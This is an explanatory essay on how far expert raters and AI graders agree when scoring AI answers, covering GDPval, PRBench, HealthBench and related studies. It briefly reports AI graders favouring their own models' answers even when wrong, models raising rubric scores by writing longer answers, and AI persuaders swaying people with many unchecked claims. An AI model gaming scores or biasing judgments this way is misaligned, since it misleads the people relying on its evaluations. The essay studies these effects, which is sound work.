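Endorse is harder to rate because the rater has to interpret what a reply implies. Suppose a user complains about a sister who missed her wedding, and the model replies that anyone would be hurt to be treated like that. One rater may read this as sympathy, while another may think the model has accepted that the sister behaved badly. Agreement on Endorse was the lowest of the three, even though the researchers deliberately included replies with high and low Endorse scores, which should have raised the measured agreement. With only 60 replies, the true level of agreement could be anywhere from almost none to fairly good.

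The clinicians' scores were also closer together than you would expect from their kappas. On communication, 72% of scores were within half a point of the other clinicians' average, and on correctness 78% were. But this is easy to achieve on a three-point scale when most answers score well, and the average correctness score was 1.32.

More training doesn't necessarily produce high agreement. Globerson and colleagues revised their rubric where raters disagreed or found it ambiguous, and calibrated the raters over several rounds, but agreement was still only moderate. Part of the difficulty was deciding whether a conversation contained enough evidence to score.

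Experts seem to agree most about whether an answer contains a specific item, less about whether its advice is right, and least about broad qualities such as communication. This fits the near-perfect agreement on ProfBench, where raters checked answers against detailed criteria. So a project can raise its agreement figures by dropping the questions that require the most judgement, even if it hired experts to answer them.

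### Experts judging human work

These levels of agreement look less bad when compared with journal peer review. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Agreement between reviewers averaged 0.17 by kappa and 0.34 by the intraclass correlation and similar measures. The maternal-health clinicians agreed more than that on correctness, although a short answer is easier to judge than a whole paper.

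The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice tested its reviewing by sending some papers to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (25.9%). *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) concludes that only half of the papers presented would have been the same if a different committee had chosen them. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23.0% of them.

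The 2021 committees agreed on 77% of papers, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance because they accepted only 22.7% of them. Two committees choosing that share at random would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35% of papers. The actual committees disagreed on 23.0%, so kappa is 1 − 0.230/0.351, or about 0.34. As in 2014, each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. These figures compare committee decisions, each of which drew on several reviewers' scores, rather than individual ratings.

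Choosing reviewers for their subject expertise may not increase agreement. Hesselberg and colleagues found, contrary to their expectation, that reviewers chosen this way disagreed more than ordinary panel members, by about 15% of the average level of disagreement. The funders didn't assign reviewers at random, so the specialists may have received harder applications. People who know a field well may also have stronger and more varied views about what is good in it. Disagreement was highest in the humanities and lowest in mathematics and the natural sciences, although the gap was modest (about 13% of the average). An earlier Austrian study found higher reliability in the humanities than in the biosciences, so the order of the fields isn't settled.

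### How many raters are enough?

Averaging several raters' scores makes them more reliable because independent errors partly cancel out. Suppose 40% of the variance in a single rater's scores comes from real differences between answers and 60% from error, which makes the reliability 0.4. Averaging three raters' scores keeps all of the variance from real differences but only a third of the error variance, so the reliability rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.67.

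The Spearman–Brown formula gives the result for any number of raters *k*, where *r* is the reliability of one:

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If a single rater's reliability is 0.4, the average of five raters' scores would have a reliability of 0.77 and the average of ten would have 0.87, so each extra rater adds less than the one before. At the Norwegian funders, a single reviewer's reliability was between 0.18 and 0.29. Applications typically had three to five reviewers, which raised the reliability of the average score to between 0.50 and 0.65. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that reaching 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, would take between 8 and 14 reviewers per application.

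Replacing experts with a crowd can require far more people. Chi and colleagues also asked 94 ordinary US adults to rate replies, and a single adult's reliability on Endorse was 0.08. By the formula, each reply would need ratings from 35 adults for the average to reach a reliability of 0.75. That average would still measure what ordinary adults perceive, which may differ from what a trained counsellor would notice.

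### The ceiling that unreliable ratings create

Unreliable ratings also limit how good a model can look. Researchers often test an automated grader, an AI model that scores answers in place of a human, by correlating its scores with those of experts. A perfect grader would give each answer a score equal to its true quality, *T*. The expert's rating is *X* = *T* + *E*, where *E* is random error unrelated to *T*.

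The correlation between the two is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, σ*T* and σ*X*. Because the error is unrelated to true quality, the covariance is just the variance of *T*, so

correlation = σ*T*² / (σ*T* × σ*X*) = σ*T* / σ*X*

Reliability is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from true quality, σ*T*² / σ*X*². The correlation between the ratings and true quality is therefore the square root of the reliability. Because experts make errors, even a perfect grader can be expected to correlate at only 0.63 with a single expert whose ratings have a reliability of 0.4. With the average of three such experts, the expected correlation rises to 0.82.

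In the emotional-support study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the average of the two counsellors on Endorse (kappa 0.65) more than the counsellors agreed with each other (0.40). As Chi and colleagues point out, this doesn't mean that the model outperformed them, because an average of two people is a steadier target than one person. If we treat these kappas as reliabilities and correlations, the same calculation gives the counsellors' average a reliability of 0.57 and the model a ceiling of about 0.76. The model came fairly close to that, but the uncertainty in the 0.40 means that the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.88, so 60 replies are too few to say how close.

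The calculation assumes that raters agree only because they are all responding to true quality. If they all favour long answers, that preference also increases their agreement and raises the reliability figure. A grader that judges only quality will then fall short of the ceiling, which a grader with the same preference for length can reach. A grader near the ceiling predicts these experts' ratings well, but this is useful only to the extent that their judgement is sound.

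### Why averaging doesn't always help

The Spearman–Brown formula treats all disagreement as random error, such as a misreading or a lapse of attention. For example, one of the linguistics students marked "And I remember we got really badly lost" as containing no evaluation. Imamovic and colleagues suggest tiredness as one cause, and think the student would have noticed the mistake at once in a discussion. Averaging works well on mistakes like this because another rater is unlikely to make the same one.

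The way to measure random error is to have experts rate the same answers again after a delay, but studies of AI answers rarely do this. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists looked at the same borderline breast biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. In another study, agreement between pathologists on such cases was 48%. Much of the apparent disagreement between experts may come from variation in each expert's own judgment from day to day.

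Raters can also be consistently severe or lenient. This distorts a comparison when a harsh rater scores only model A and a generous one scores only model B, because B will look better than it is. If both raters score every answer, their differences don't affect which model comes out ahead. Averaging over a mixed panel reduces the problem but doesn't correct for leniency that the whole panel shares, perhaps because the guidelines encourage it. It is better to have each rater score answers from every model, then compare the models within each rater's scores.

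Differences in leniency seem to explain little of the disagreement among physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians mark whether answers to health questions meet set criteria. They found that differences in leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the marks, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. They attribute the remaining 81.8% to physicians' reactions to particular cases and to inconsistency in each physician's own marking.

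The 81.8% figure overstates the disagreement because it also includes real differences in the quality of the answers. A rough correction starts from the 22.5% of cases on which physicians disagreed. When two raters each give a yes-or-no mark, the variance due to the raters is half the disagreement rate, which here is about 0.11 out of a total variance of 0.18. Disagreement then makes up about 60% of the variance, and leniency accounts for only about 4% of the disagreement.

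Experts may also disagree about what a good answer is. One doctor might want a chatbot to send anyone with a severe headache to a clinic, while another thinks needless alarm does more harm. If they score the same answer 5 and 1, the average is 3, which neither would defend. Hiring 50 more doctors would show how common each view is, but the average would still depend on who was on the panel. It's better to report the split, or decide which standard the test should apply and write it into the rubric.

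High agreement doesn't show that raters are right. On talks about entertainment, the linguistics students agreed with each other more than on most other subjects, but when Imamovic and colleagues added the senior linguist's labels, agreement was among the lowest. The students may have shared the same misunderstanding, in which case adding more students with the same training would not have corrected it.

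Some apparent differences of opinion between experts come from badly specified tasks. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out information that the answer depended on. Where the question was clear but the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. Medical uncertainty need not cause disagreement, since doctors can agree that the right answer is to admit that nobody knows. Asking clearer questions should therefore remove some disagreement, but probably not most of it, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

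## What do expert-graded tests of professional work measure?

Short, checkable questions like those in Humanity's Last Exam cover little of a lawyer's or a nurse's daily work. That work produces documents such as memos and care plans, so tests of it have to rely on the judgement of people who know the job. Most of these tests use either rubrics or blind pairwise comparisons, in which experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

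### GDPval: a model's work against a professional's

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, a test named after gross domestic product, to measure what models can do at work before the effects appear in economic data. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built the test.

GDPval covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the mainly digital occupations that earned the most in total wages. GPT-4o classified each task listed for an occupation in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what workers do, as digital or not. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting for factors such as importance and frequency.

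OpenAI then recruited people from those occupations with at least four years' experience (the average was 14). It accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each expert supplied a request based on real work, any reference files, and a finished product. In one task, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), a mechanical engineer has to design a test bench for a cable winding system and deliver a 3D model and a slide presentation. OpenAI's models flagged possible problems with each task, and at least three human reviewers checked it. The full set has 1,320 tasks, each of which takes a professional about seven hours on average. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation.

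For the published tasks, other experts from the same occupation saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work and explained their ranking. OpenAI ran each model three times per task and had three people grade each result, giving nine comparisons per task for each model. Experts spent an average of 109 minutes grading a task for the first time, much longer than the five-minute ratings that Google's contractors described.

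The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI removed model names from the files but did not change the text. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders could have guessed which model wrote a file, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The main figure is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the grader judged the model's work at least as good as the professional's. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, reached 47.6%. GPT-4o, then about 15 months old, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*.

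A win-or-tie rate of 50% marks the point where a model equals a professional only if there are no ties. Two equally good professionals who tie in 20% of comparisons would each win 40%, so each would have a win-or-tie rate of 60%. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use* describes an OpenAI chart that nonetheless draws the human baseline at 50%.

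### How much agreement is 71%?

Patwardhan and colleagues report that human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, and that an automated grader agreed with humans 66% of the time. "Agreed" has an unusual meaning here. A grader's verdict *H* is 1 for preferring the model's product, 0 for preferring the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is the average of

1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

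so a tie and a preference count as half an agreement.

The paper gives no chance level for this measure, but two graders choosing at random would score 50% if they never declared a tie, and 5/9, or 56%, if they chose among all three verdicts. The human graders' 70.8% (the unrounded figure) is therefore only 15 to 21 points better than chance. Corrected for chance as kappa is, it becomes 0.34 to 0.42.

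The same correction for chance turns the automated grader's 65.7% agreement into a score between 0.23 and 0.31. That is about two thirds to three quarters of the human score, although the grader's raw agreement is, as OpenAI says, within five percentage points of the human figure.

Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are less directly applicable because the verdicts are ordered. But weighted kappa is designed for ordered verdicts, and the corrected figures above are a version of it.

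Graders agree by chance more often when one verdict is common, as with the two lawyers who passed most answers. For GPT-4o, which lost 86% of its comparisons, chance agreement is about 76%. Graders agreed more about the weaker models, which the paper attributes to weak work being easier to tell from a professional's. That may be true, but some of the increase would appear even if graders had chosen verdicts at random in the same proportions.

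Noisy grading also pulls win rates towards 50%. If every disagreement were a random error, 71% agreement would imply that each grader picks the worse product about 18% of the time. A model whose work was better in 10% of tasks would then win 24% of comparisons, and one whose work was always better would win only 82%. This assumption is too simple, since such graders could not have produced a win rate as low as GPT-4o's 13.7%. Graders presumably make fewer errors when the gap in quality is wide. But noise probably still raised the scores of the weaker models of 2025, and it may lower those of stronger ones now.

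### GDPval scores since the launch

OpenAI later reported much higher scores for its own models. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, was at least as good as the professional in 83% of comparisons, up from 70.9% for GPT-5.2, according to Techzine's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4*. Human experts graded the launch results, but Techzine doesn't say who graded the later ones, which matters because an automated grader is also available.

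IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (November 2026) reported results on "GDPval v2", an internal OpenAI follow-up with longer projects in fields such as consulting and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The article doesn't identify any graders or give an absolute score, so it doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

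Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, adapted the published tasks and ranks models on them by Elo, the rating system from chess. It put GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so graders would be expected to prefer Astra's work about 44% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, and may have scored lower because it stopped too soon.

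How a model presents its work matters too. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 won 46% of comparisons when the product was a PDF and 14% when it was plain text. The Decoder suspects that attractive layout swayed the graders, although Patwardhan and colleagues note that the plain-text tasks come from different occupations. When they gave GPT-5 extra instructions, largely about checking its formatting, its win rate rose by five points. Clients care whether a slide is legible, so this is a real improvement in the product, but it is only weak evidence that the model had become better at accounting.

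### How a rubric becomes a score

*PRBench*, Scale AI's November 2025 test of legal and financial questions, has 1,100 questions and 19,356 criteria, written by 182 professionals. Each criterion must be a true-or-false statement about one thing and contain everything a grader needs to check it.

Criteria have weights from −10 to 10, as in LexRubric. An answer must meet the criteria weighted 8 or more to address the question. One criterion with a negative weight is "The response discusses IRC Section 355", a US tax rule on corporate spin-offs that is irrelevant to the question being graded.

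PRBench uses HealthBench's scoring method. The grader adds up the weights of all the criteria that an answer meets, including the negative ones, and divides by the total of the positive weights. Here are two answers to an invented tax question, in which only the wording about Section 355 comes from PRBench:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct tax treatment of the sale | +10 | Yes | No |
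| Gives the filing deadline | +6 | No | Yes |
| Explains which records to keep | +4 | Yes | Yes |
| Discusses IRC Section 355 | −5 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 9/20 = 45% | 10/20 = 50% |

Answer B scores higher even though it gets the tax treatment wrong, which makes it inadequate by PRBench's definition. A client would be better off with answer A. Averaging over hundreds of questions doesn't remove this problem, because two models can have the same average score but fail very different numbers of essential criteria. Reporting how often each model misses an essential criterion would help distinguish them.

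An independent expert marked each rubric criterion "agree" or "disagree", and the experts agreed with 93.9% of them. With about 18 criteria per question, they disputed roughly one per question. This shows that the criteria are mostly sound, but not that they are complete, because a reviewer can agree with every criterion and still think that something important is missing.

The best of the 20 models tested on PRBench scored 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. The abstract reports 0.39 and 0.37, which come from a "Hard" subset of the questions on which those same models did worst on average. Choosing questions this way guarantees lower scores. Humanity's Last Exam used a similar but stricter filter, which kept only questions that models failed completely.

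Nor does 0.50 mean half as good as a lawyer. In OpenAI's HealthBench, doctors working alone scored lower than the models.

### HealthBench and the doctors who couldn't improve the answers

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the benchmark has 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria, which 262 physicians helped to create. Some conversations came from people trying to make models fail, and others were synthetic. The model writes the next reply in each conversation. Criteria might require a particular fact or, as HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) notes, penalise technical jargon.

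OpenAI also tested whether physicians could do better than the models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the replies physicians wrote alone scored lowest. Other physicians tried to improve the models' replies, and succeeded with the models of September 2024 but not with those of April 2025.

This is decent evidence that the models got better at writing the kind of reply that scores well on HealthBench, but it doesn't show that doctors had nothing useful to add. If a doctor removes a needlessly frightening sentence, the score rises only if the rubric has a criterion about it. OpenAI also cautions that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers, so their low scores partly reflect an unfamiliar task. A better test of the edits would be to have other physicians compare the original and edited replies blind.

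In 2026 OpenAI released a harder successor, HealthBench Professional, which uses questions from clinicians. *MDIA* (2026), an outside study, reports that OpenAI selected its 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations, and that the best published score was 0.590, by a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI says GPT-5.4 beat physicians who had unlimited time and web access. Lack of time or web access therefore wouldn't explain the physicians' lower scores, but the unfamiliar format still might.

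*InclusionMed* (2026) explains that the successor also adjusts scores for length. Without this adjustment, a model can raise its score by writing more, since each extra correct fact may meet another criterion and padding doesn't lower the score unless the rubric has a criterion against it. Longer answers don't always score higher, though. On PRBench, three models wrote nearly twice as much as the best-scoring models but scored lower.

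### Can an automated grader replace the expert?

Running 20 models three times each on PRBench requires more than a million marks (19,356 × 20 × 3). Paying lawyers to do this would be too expensive, so an AI model does the marking.

To see how well this works, the PRBench researchers had two experts and several AI models mark the same answers to 101 questions:

| Grader | Average kappa with an expert |
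|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| Another expert | 0.589 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |

The best automated graders agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, showed similar agreement with physicians.

By the earlier ceiling calculation, a perfect grader would have a kappa of about 0.77 (√0.589) with a single expert. The automated grader's kappa of 0.605 therefore suggests that it is only about as accurate as one expert, who makes plenty of mistakes. Random mistakes mostly average out over thousands of criteria, so one expert's accuracy may be good enough for ranking models.

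A grader's bias towards certain models would not average out. In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 was both the grader and one of the models that outscored the physicians. GDPval's automated grader, which runs on GPT-5, agreed less well with human experts when it judged work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier research showing that models often favour their own answers. The problem may be smaller in HealthBench, because its yes-or-no criteria leave less room for favouritism than an overall preference does.

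OpenAI also excluded 12 of the 220 GDPval tasks from automated grading, for example because they required internet access or a programming language that the grader couldn't run. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't regard the automated grader as a full substitute for them.

### Workers' ratings of thousands of tasks

GDPval covers 44 occupations in depth. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader range of work in less depth. The researchers, at MIT FutureTech, started with 18,786 O*NET task statements and kept the roughly 63% for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the worker's time. GPT-5 then turned each remaining task into scenarios of around 150 words and checked that a model could complete them in text, using only the information provided.

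The researchers collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models. They recruited US workers through Prolific, an online survey platform, and required at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each worker first confirmed that a scenario was realistic, then rated five models' answers to it. The researchers didn't tell the workers that AI had written the answers.

Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 by how a hypothetical manager would see it. A 7 meant the answer was just sufficient and usable without edits, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better than that. The study counted 7 or more as a success. The researchers threw out about 35% of the data because of failed attention checks, implausible time estimates and similar problems.

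The first version, from March 2026, used 17,205 ratings on more than 3,000 tasks. For tasks that take a person three to four hours, it estimated that the best models' success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

Mertens and colleagues replaced these figures in July 2026, using more than 60,000 ratings on 6,648 tasks. The new version reports that the success rate rose from 60% to above 70%, but for tasks of about an hour and a half. Its estimate of how success falls with task length implies a rise from about 58% to 68% on tasks of three to four hours. So models started higher than the first version suggested and improved a bit less.

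The results depend heavily on what counts as success. Across all models, 60% of answers were at least sufficient, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. In the first version, the best models of early 2024 had a 50% chance of giving a sufficient answer on a three-hour task. They had the same chance of matching an average worker on a nine-minute task. Law had the lowest success rate of any job family in the revised data, at 49.8%, though lawyers may grade more harshly than other experts.

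Only one worker rated each set of five answers, so the study can't measure how often workers in the same job would accept the same answers. Mertens and colleagues think noise from disagreement between raters is unlikely to bias their estimates much, but they can't check how much there is.

The success rate in the study falls surprisingly little as tasks get longer, by only about 6.6 percentage points when a task takes ten times as long. The response format may be part of the reason, because models could answer with at most 700 words of text. One of the four-hour examples asks for a presentation of 10 to 12 slides, and one of the week-long examples asks for a nine-month training programme for future managers. A rater might well find a 700-word outline of such a programme usable, but writing one doesn't take a week. Mertens and colleagues argue that the limit should have hurt models more on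 long tasks, and that most answers were well below it. The first argument is plausible if raters penalised missing detail, but a short outline also leaves less room for visible mistakes.

### When the task doesn't come with everything it needs

In all of these tests, someone has already done part of the work by defining the task and collecting the information for it. In practice, a junior lawyer often gets a vague request and a folder of documents, and has to work out what the client needs.

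To measure how much the context in GDPval's requests matters, OpenAI shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find certain data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter versions, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context.

Medical studies have found similar results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with a cancer of the upper throat. Every model made worse decisions when the researchers replaced a focused request with a broad one and kept the patient information the same. A detailed checklist improved decisions, but the models then followed safety requirements less well and made more claims that the records didn't support.

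Real work also involves follow-up requests. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models four linked requests from a doctor and failed the whole session if any response was weak. If failures were independent, a model that handles each request well 90% of the time would pass about 66% of such sessions (0.9⁴).

The largest contrast with GDPval is GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the best model passed only 12% of its tasks, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. In one finance task, the model has to search about 2,000 files for the facts of a company purchase. Under30CEO is a small business site summarising another report, so these details need some caution. The 12% also doesn't contradict GDPval's 83%, because GDPx measures how often models pass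 harder tasks, while GDPval measures how often their work is at least as good as one professional's. To compare the two figures, we would also need to know how many professionals pass GDPx.

OpenAI accepts much of this criticism. Patwardhan and colleagues list two limitations: the tasks are fully specified and one-shot, and they exclude work that depends on tacit knowledge or communication between people. They promise more interactive versions. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, made a more modest claim for the results, that people can hand over some of their tasks to a model and spend the time on more valuable work. GDPval supports that claim much better than it supports the idea that a model could do a whole job.

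### Rare errors and the cost of checking

A win-or-tie rate counts every loss the same, whether the model formatted a spreadsheet poorly or advised a client to commit fraud. To measure how serious the losses were, OpenAI asked experts to re-examine GPT-5's. They judged about 29% of the losses bad or catastrophic. Roughly 3% of the losses were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In 23% of cases, the experts disagreed with the original grader and thought the model's work was better.

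GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, and nearly 2% of all its comparisons were catastrophic losses. OpenAI values the professional's time at $361 per task on average. If a firm used GPT-5's work unchecked and each catastrophic error cost more than about $20,000 on average, those errors would cost the firm more than it saved on professionals. The study gives no comparable rate for humans, because the experts re-examined only the model's losing work.

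GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than the professionals. But when Patwardhan and colleagues included an expert's time to review each product, and to redo the task when the model lost, using GPT-5 was only 1.12 times faster than having the expert do everything. Using GPT-4o was slower than having the expert work alone.

Averages over rubric criteria can hide serious errors in the same way. In the cancer study, the models' average safety scores ranged from 77.5 to 97.1 out of 100. Each case had four or five safety criteria, so a model that meets 90% of them will fail at least one in about 40% of cases. When the models had to determine how far the cancer had spread, the typical model failed at least one safety criterion in 87.7% of cases.

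HealthBench partly addresses this by measuring how good a model's worst reply is across repeated attempts. OpenAI said its newer models had become much better on this measure but still needed improvement.

### When developers grade their own models

OpenAI created GDPval and both versions of HealthBench, and it sells the models that now do well on them. *MDIA* warns that this can create a conflict of interest. Even without cheating, a company naturally writes tests about the things it is trying to improve, and it can choose which results to announce.

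OpenAI has a reasonable defence for GDPval. A competitor's model ranked first in the launch results, and OpenAI published 220 tasks so that others could run them, as Artificial Analysis did. The defence is weaker for GDPval v2, because outsiders can't repeat a comparison on internal tasks.

A test maker that is independent of the model developers may still have an interest in the results. Scale AI, which made PRBench, sells expert-written training data, and low scores help persuade its customers that their models still need that data.

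## When do expert raters miss what is wrong with an answer?

Two raters who agree may be making the same mistake. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used 319 multiple-choice questions from a collection of medical exam material, chosen because they were hard for GPT-4. Two clinicians answered each question and assessed a long answer by an early-2024 version of GPT-4, which got 80% of the questions wrong according to the answer key. The clinicians could look things up online, and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question.

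The two clinicians chose the same option on about 194 questions. On 97 questions, neither chose the option in the key. The paper reports that they agreed on 60.8% of all the questions and 51.8% of the 222 where at least one of them chose the key's option, which implies that they chose the same option on about 79 of the 97 where neither did. If they had picked at random among the four options not in the key, they would have matched on about 24. So when the two clinicians agreed, their answer differed from the key about 41% of the time.

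Some of those 79 cases are probably errors in the answer key. Selecting questions that a model gets "wrong" also selects questions with wrong keys, as happened in Humanity's Last Exam. The clinicians had mostly trained to UK standards, while the questions assume US practice. They also saw the same confident answer from GPT-4, which may have led both to the same mistake. An agreement rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

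### Style

Raters can also make the same error because they respond to the same surface feature. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) looked for this in short stories. Seven undergraduates in English and psychology compared 60 pairs of stories without knowing which model wrote which. One story in each pair came from a reasoning model (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1), and the other came from GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. Automated graders scored the same stories for qualities such as empathy and engagement.

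The students barely agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07) and preferred the reasoning model's story 55% of the time. The automated graders were far more consistent. Their combined score favoured the reasoning model in 59 of 60 pairs, including 19 of the 20 DeepSeek pairs, where the students slightly preferred the other model. Anyone choosing between the two panels by agreement alone would have picked the automated graders.

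The graders gave higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences (the correlation was −0.70), and the reasoning models wrote shorter sentences. Sentence length may not have caused the preference, since those stories may have shared something else the graders liked. The students weren't expert critics, and they agreed too little with each other for their ratings to be a firm standard for judging the graders wrong. The study is better evidence that graders can agree for reasons unrelated to what they are supposed to measure. The same graders' scores had tracked human ratings fairly well on an earlier set of stories that differed more in quality.

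### Length, and what the persuasion study means for graders

The best recent evidence on length comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June preprint, since revised, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere. The researchers had 6,923 people hold text conversations with AI models or human persuaders, without telling them which. In the first three of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

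The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral subject, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI model raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for a professional canvasser.

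The AI models wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and replied almost instantly. When the researchers restricted the models to human length and speed, the models' advantage over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. Participants also rated the restricted models' arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale. These models made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Length, speed and content all changed together, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of length.

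The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (correlation 0.05).

The experts in this study persuaded online survey participants, so the results don't show that a specialist grading an answer would be fooled. Changing your mind about a policy isn't necessarily an error. A grader usually has a rubric and a duty to check, and a finished answer can be long but can't overwhelm its reader with rapid replies.

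The results do suggest that finding an argument strong is poor evidence that its facts are right. Experts who grade outside their own field have to rely more on that impression. Knowing about the issue protected participants only slightly. The AI's advantage over humans was 7.0 points for participants at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 points for those at the 75th. Even the better-informed participants were presumably far from expert, so this trend is weak evidence about specialists.

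The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. This doesn't help much with grading, because raters record their scores straight away.

### Too little time and the wrong specialism

If every rater has only five minutes, as some of Google's contractors reported, they will probably all skip the same difficult passage. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at AI conferences. Submissions have grown so fast that conferences match papers to reviewers automatically, and many reviews come from researchers who are inexperienced or work on something else. NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but not to verify every line, so an entire panel could miss an error in a proof.

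This evidence describes the conditions under which expert raters miss flaws, but doesn't measure the effect of those conditions. Researchers could measure this by giving specialists the same flawed answers with either five minutes or an hour to review them, then repeating the test with specialists from a neighbouring field. None of the studies in this section did so.

More time doesn't always help. The clinicians in the medical study had half an hour per question and internet access, but each matched the answer key on only 51% to 59% of the questions. If this was partly because they knew UK practice better than American practice, a panel trained in different countries would have been more likely to reveal the problem.

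### Knowing that an AI wrote the answer

Recchia and colleagues changed their instructions to the clinicians partway through, which created an accidental experiment. For the first 149 questions, the clinicians knew they were assessing a language model but not that the questions were hard for the model. For the other 170, the researchers warned them that the model got only 20% right according to the answer key.

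For the one clinician who answered all 319 questions, agreement with GPT-4 fell from 69% to 58% after the warning, and agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. The nine clinicians who shared the second set of ratings showed no significant change. Practice or easier questions could also explain the improvement, since only one person changed and there was no random assignment. Still, it looks as if at least one doctor had been giving fluent answers too much credit.

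The same warning could lead raters to reject good work if most of the answers were right. The warning also tests expectations about quality, since the clinicians knew throughout that a model had written the answers. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, but expert graders may react differently. A direct test would give experts identical answers, randomly labelled as written by a model or a professional. Removing the label isn't always enough to blind a rater. GDPval's graders, for example, could have guessed which answers came from a model by the em dashes.

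### Contractors who ask an AI model

Contractors can save time by having a chatbot write the task or choose the rating. Reliable figures on how often expert contractors do this are hard to find, partly because those who do it have reason to hide it. Projects more often try to prevent it, as ProfBench did with its ban on language models. In the persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting and stopped the human persuaders from typing until their partner had replied, but neither measure would stop somebody from reading an answer off a phone.

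AI-made ratings might bias results. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of other models on mathematics, general knowledge and programming tasks with known answers. In the mathematics cases where its own answer was wrong and the other was right, the strongest model, Qwen2.5-72B, still preferred its own 86% of the time.

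Suppose experts choose a right answer over a wrong one 80% of the time, but contractors secretly use the model that wrote the wrong answer to produce 30% of the ratings. If that model picks the right answer 14% of the time, the share of correct ratings falls to about 60% (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 14%). The bias would probably be smaller if contractors used a different model, though that model may make the same mistake.

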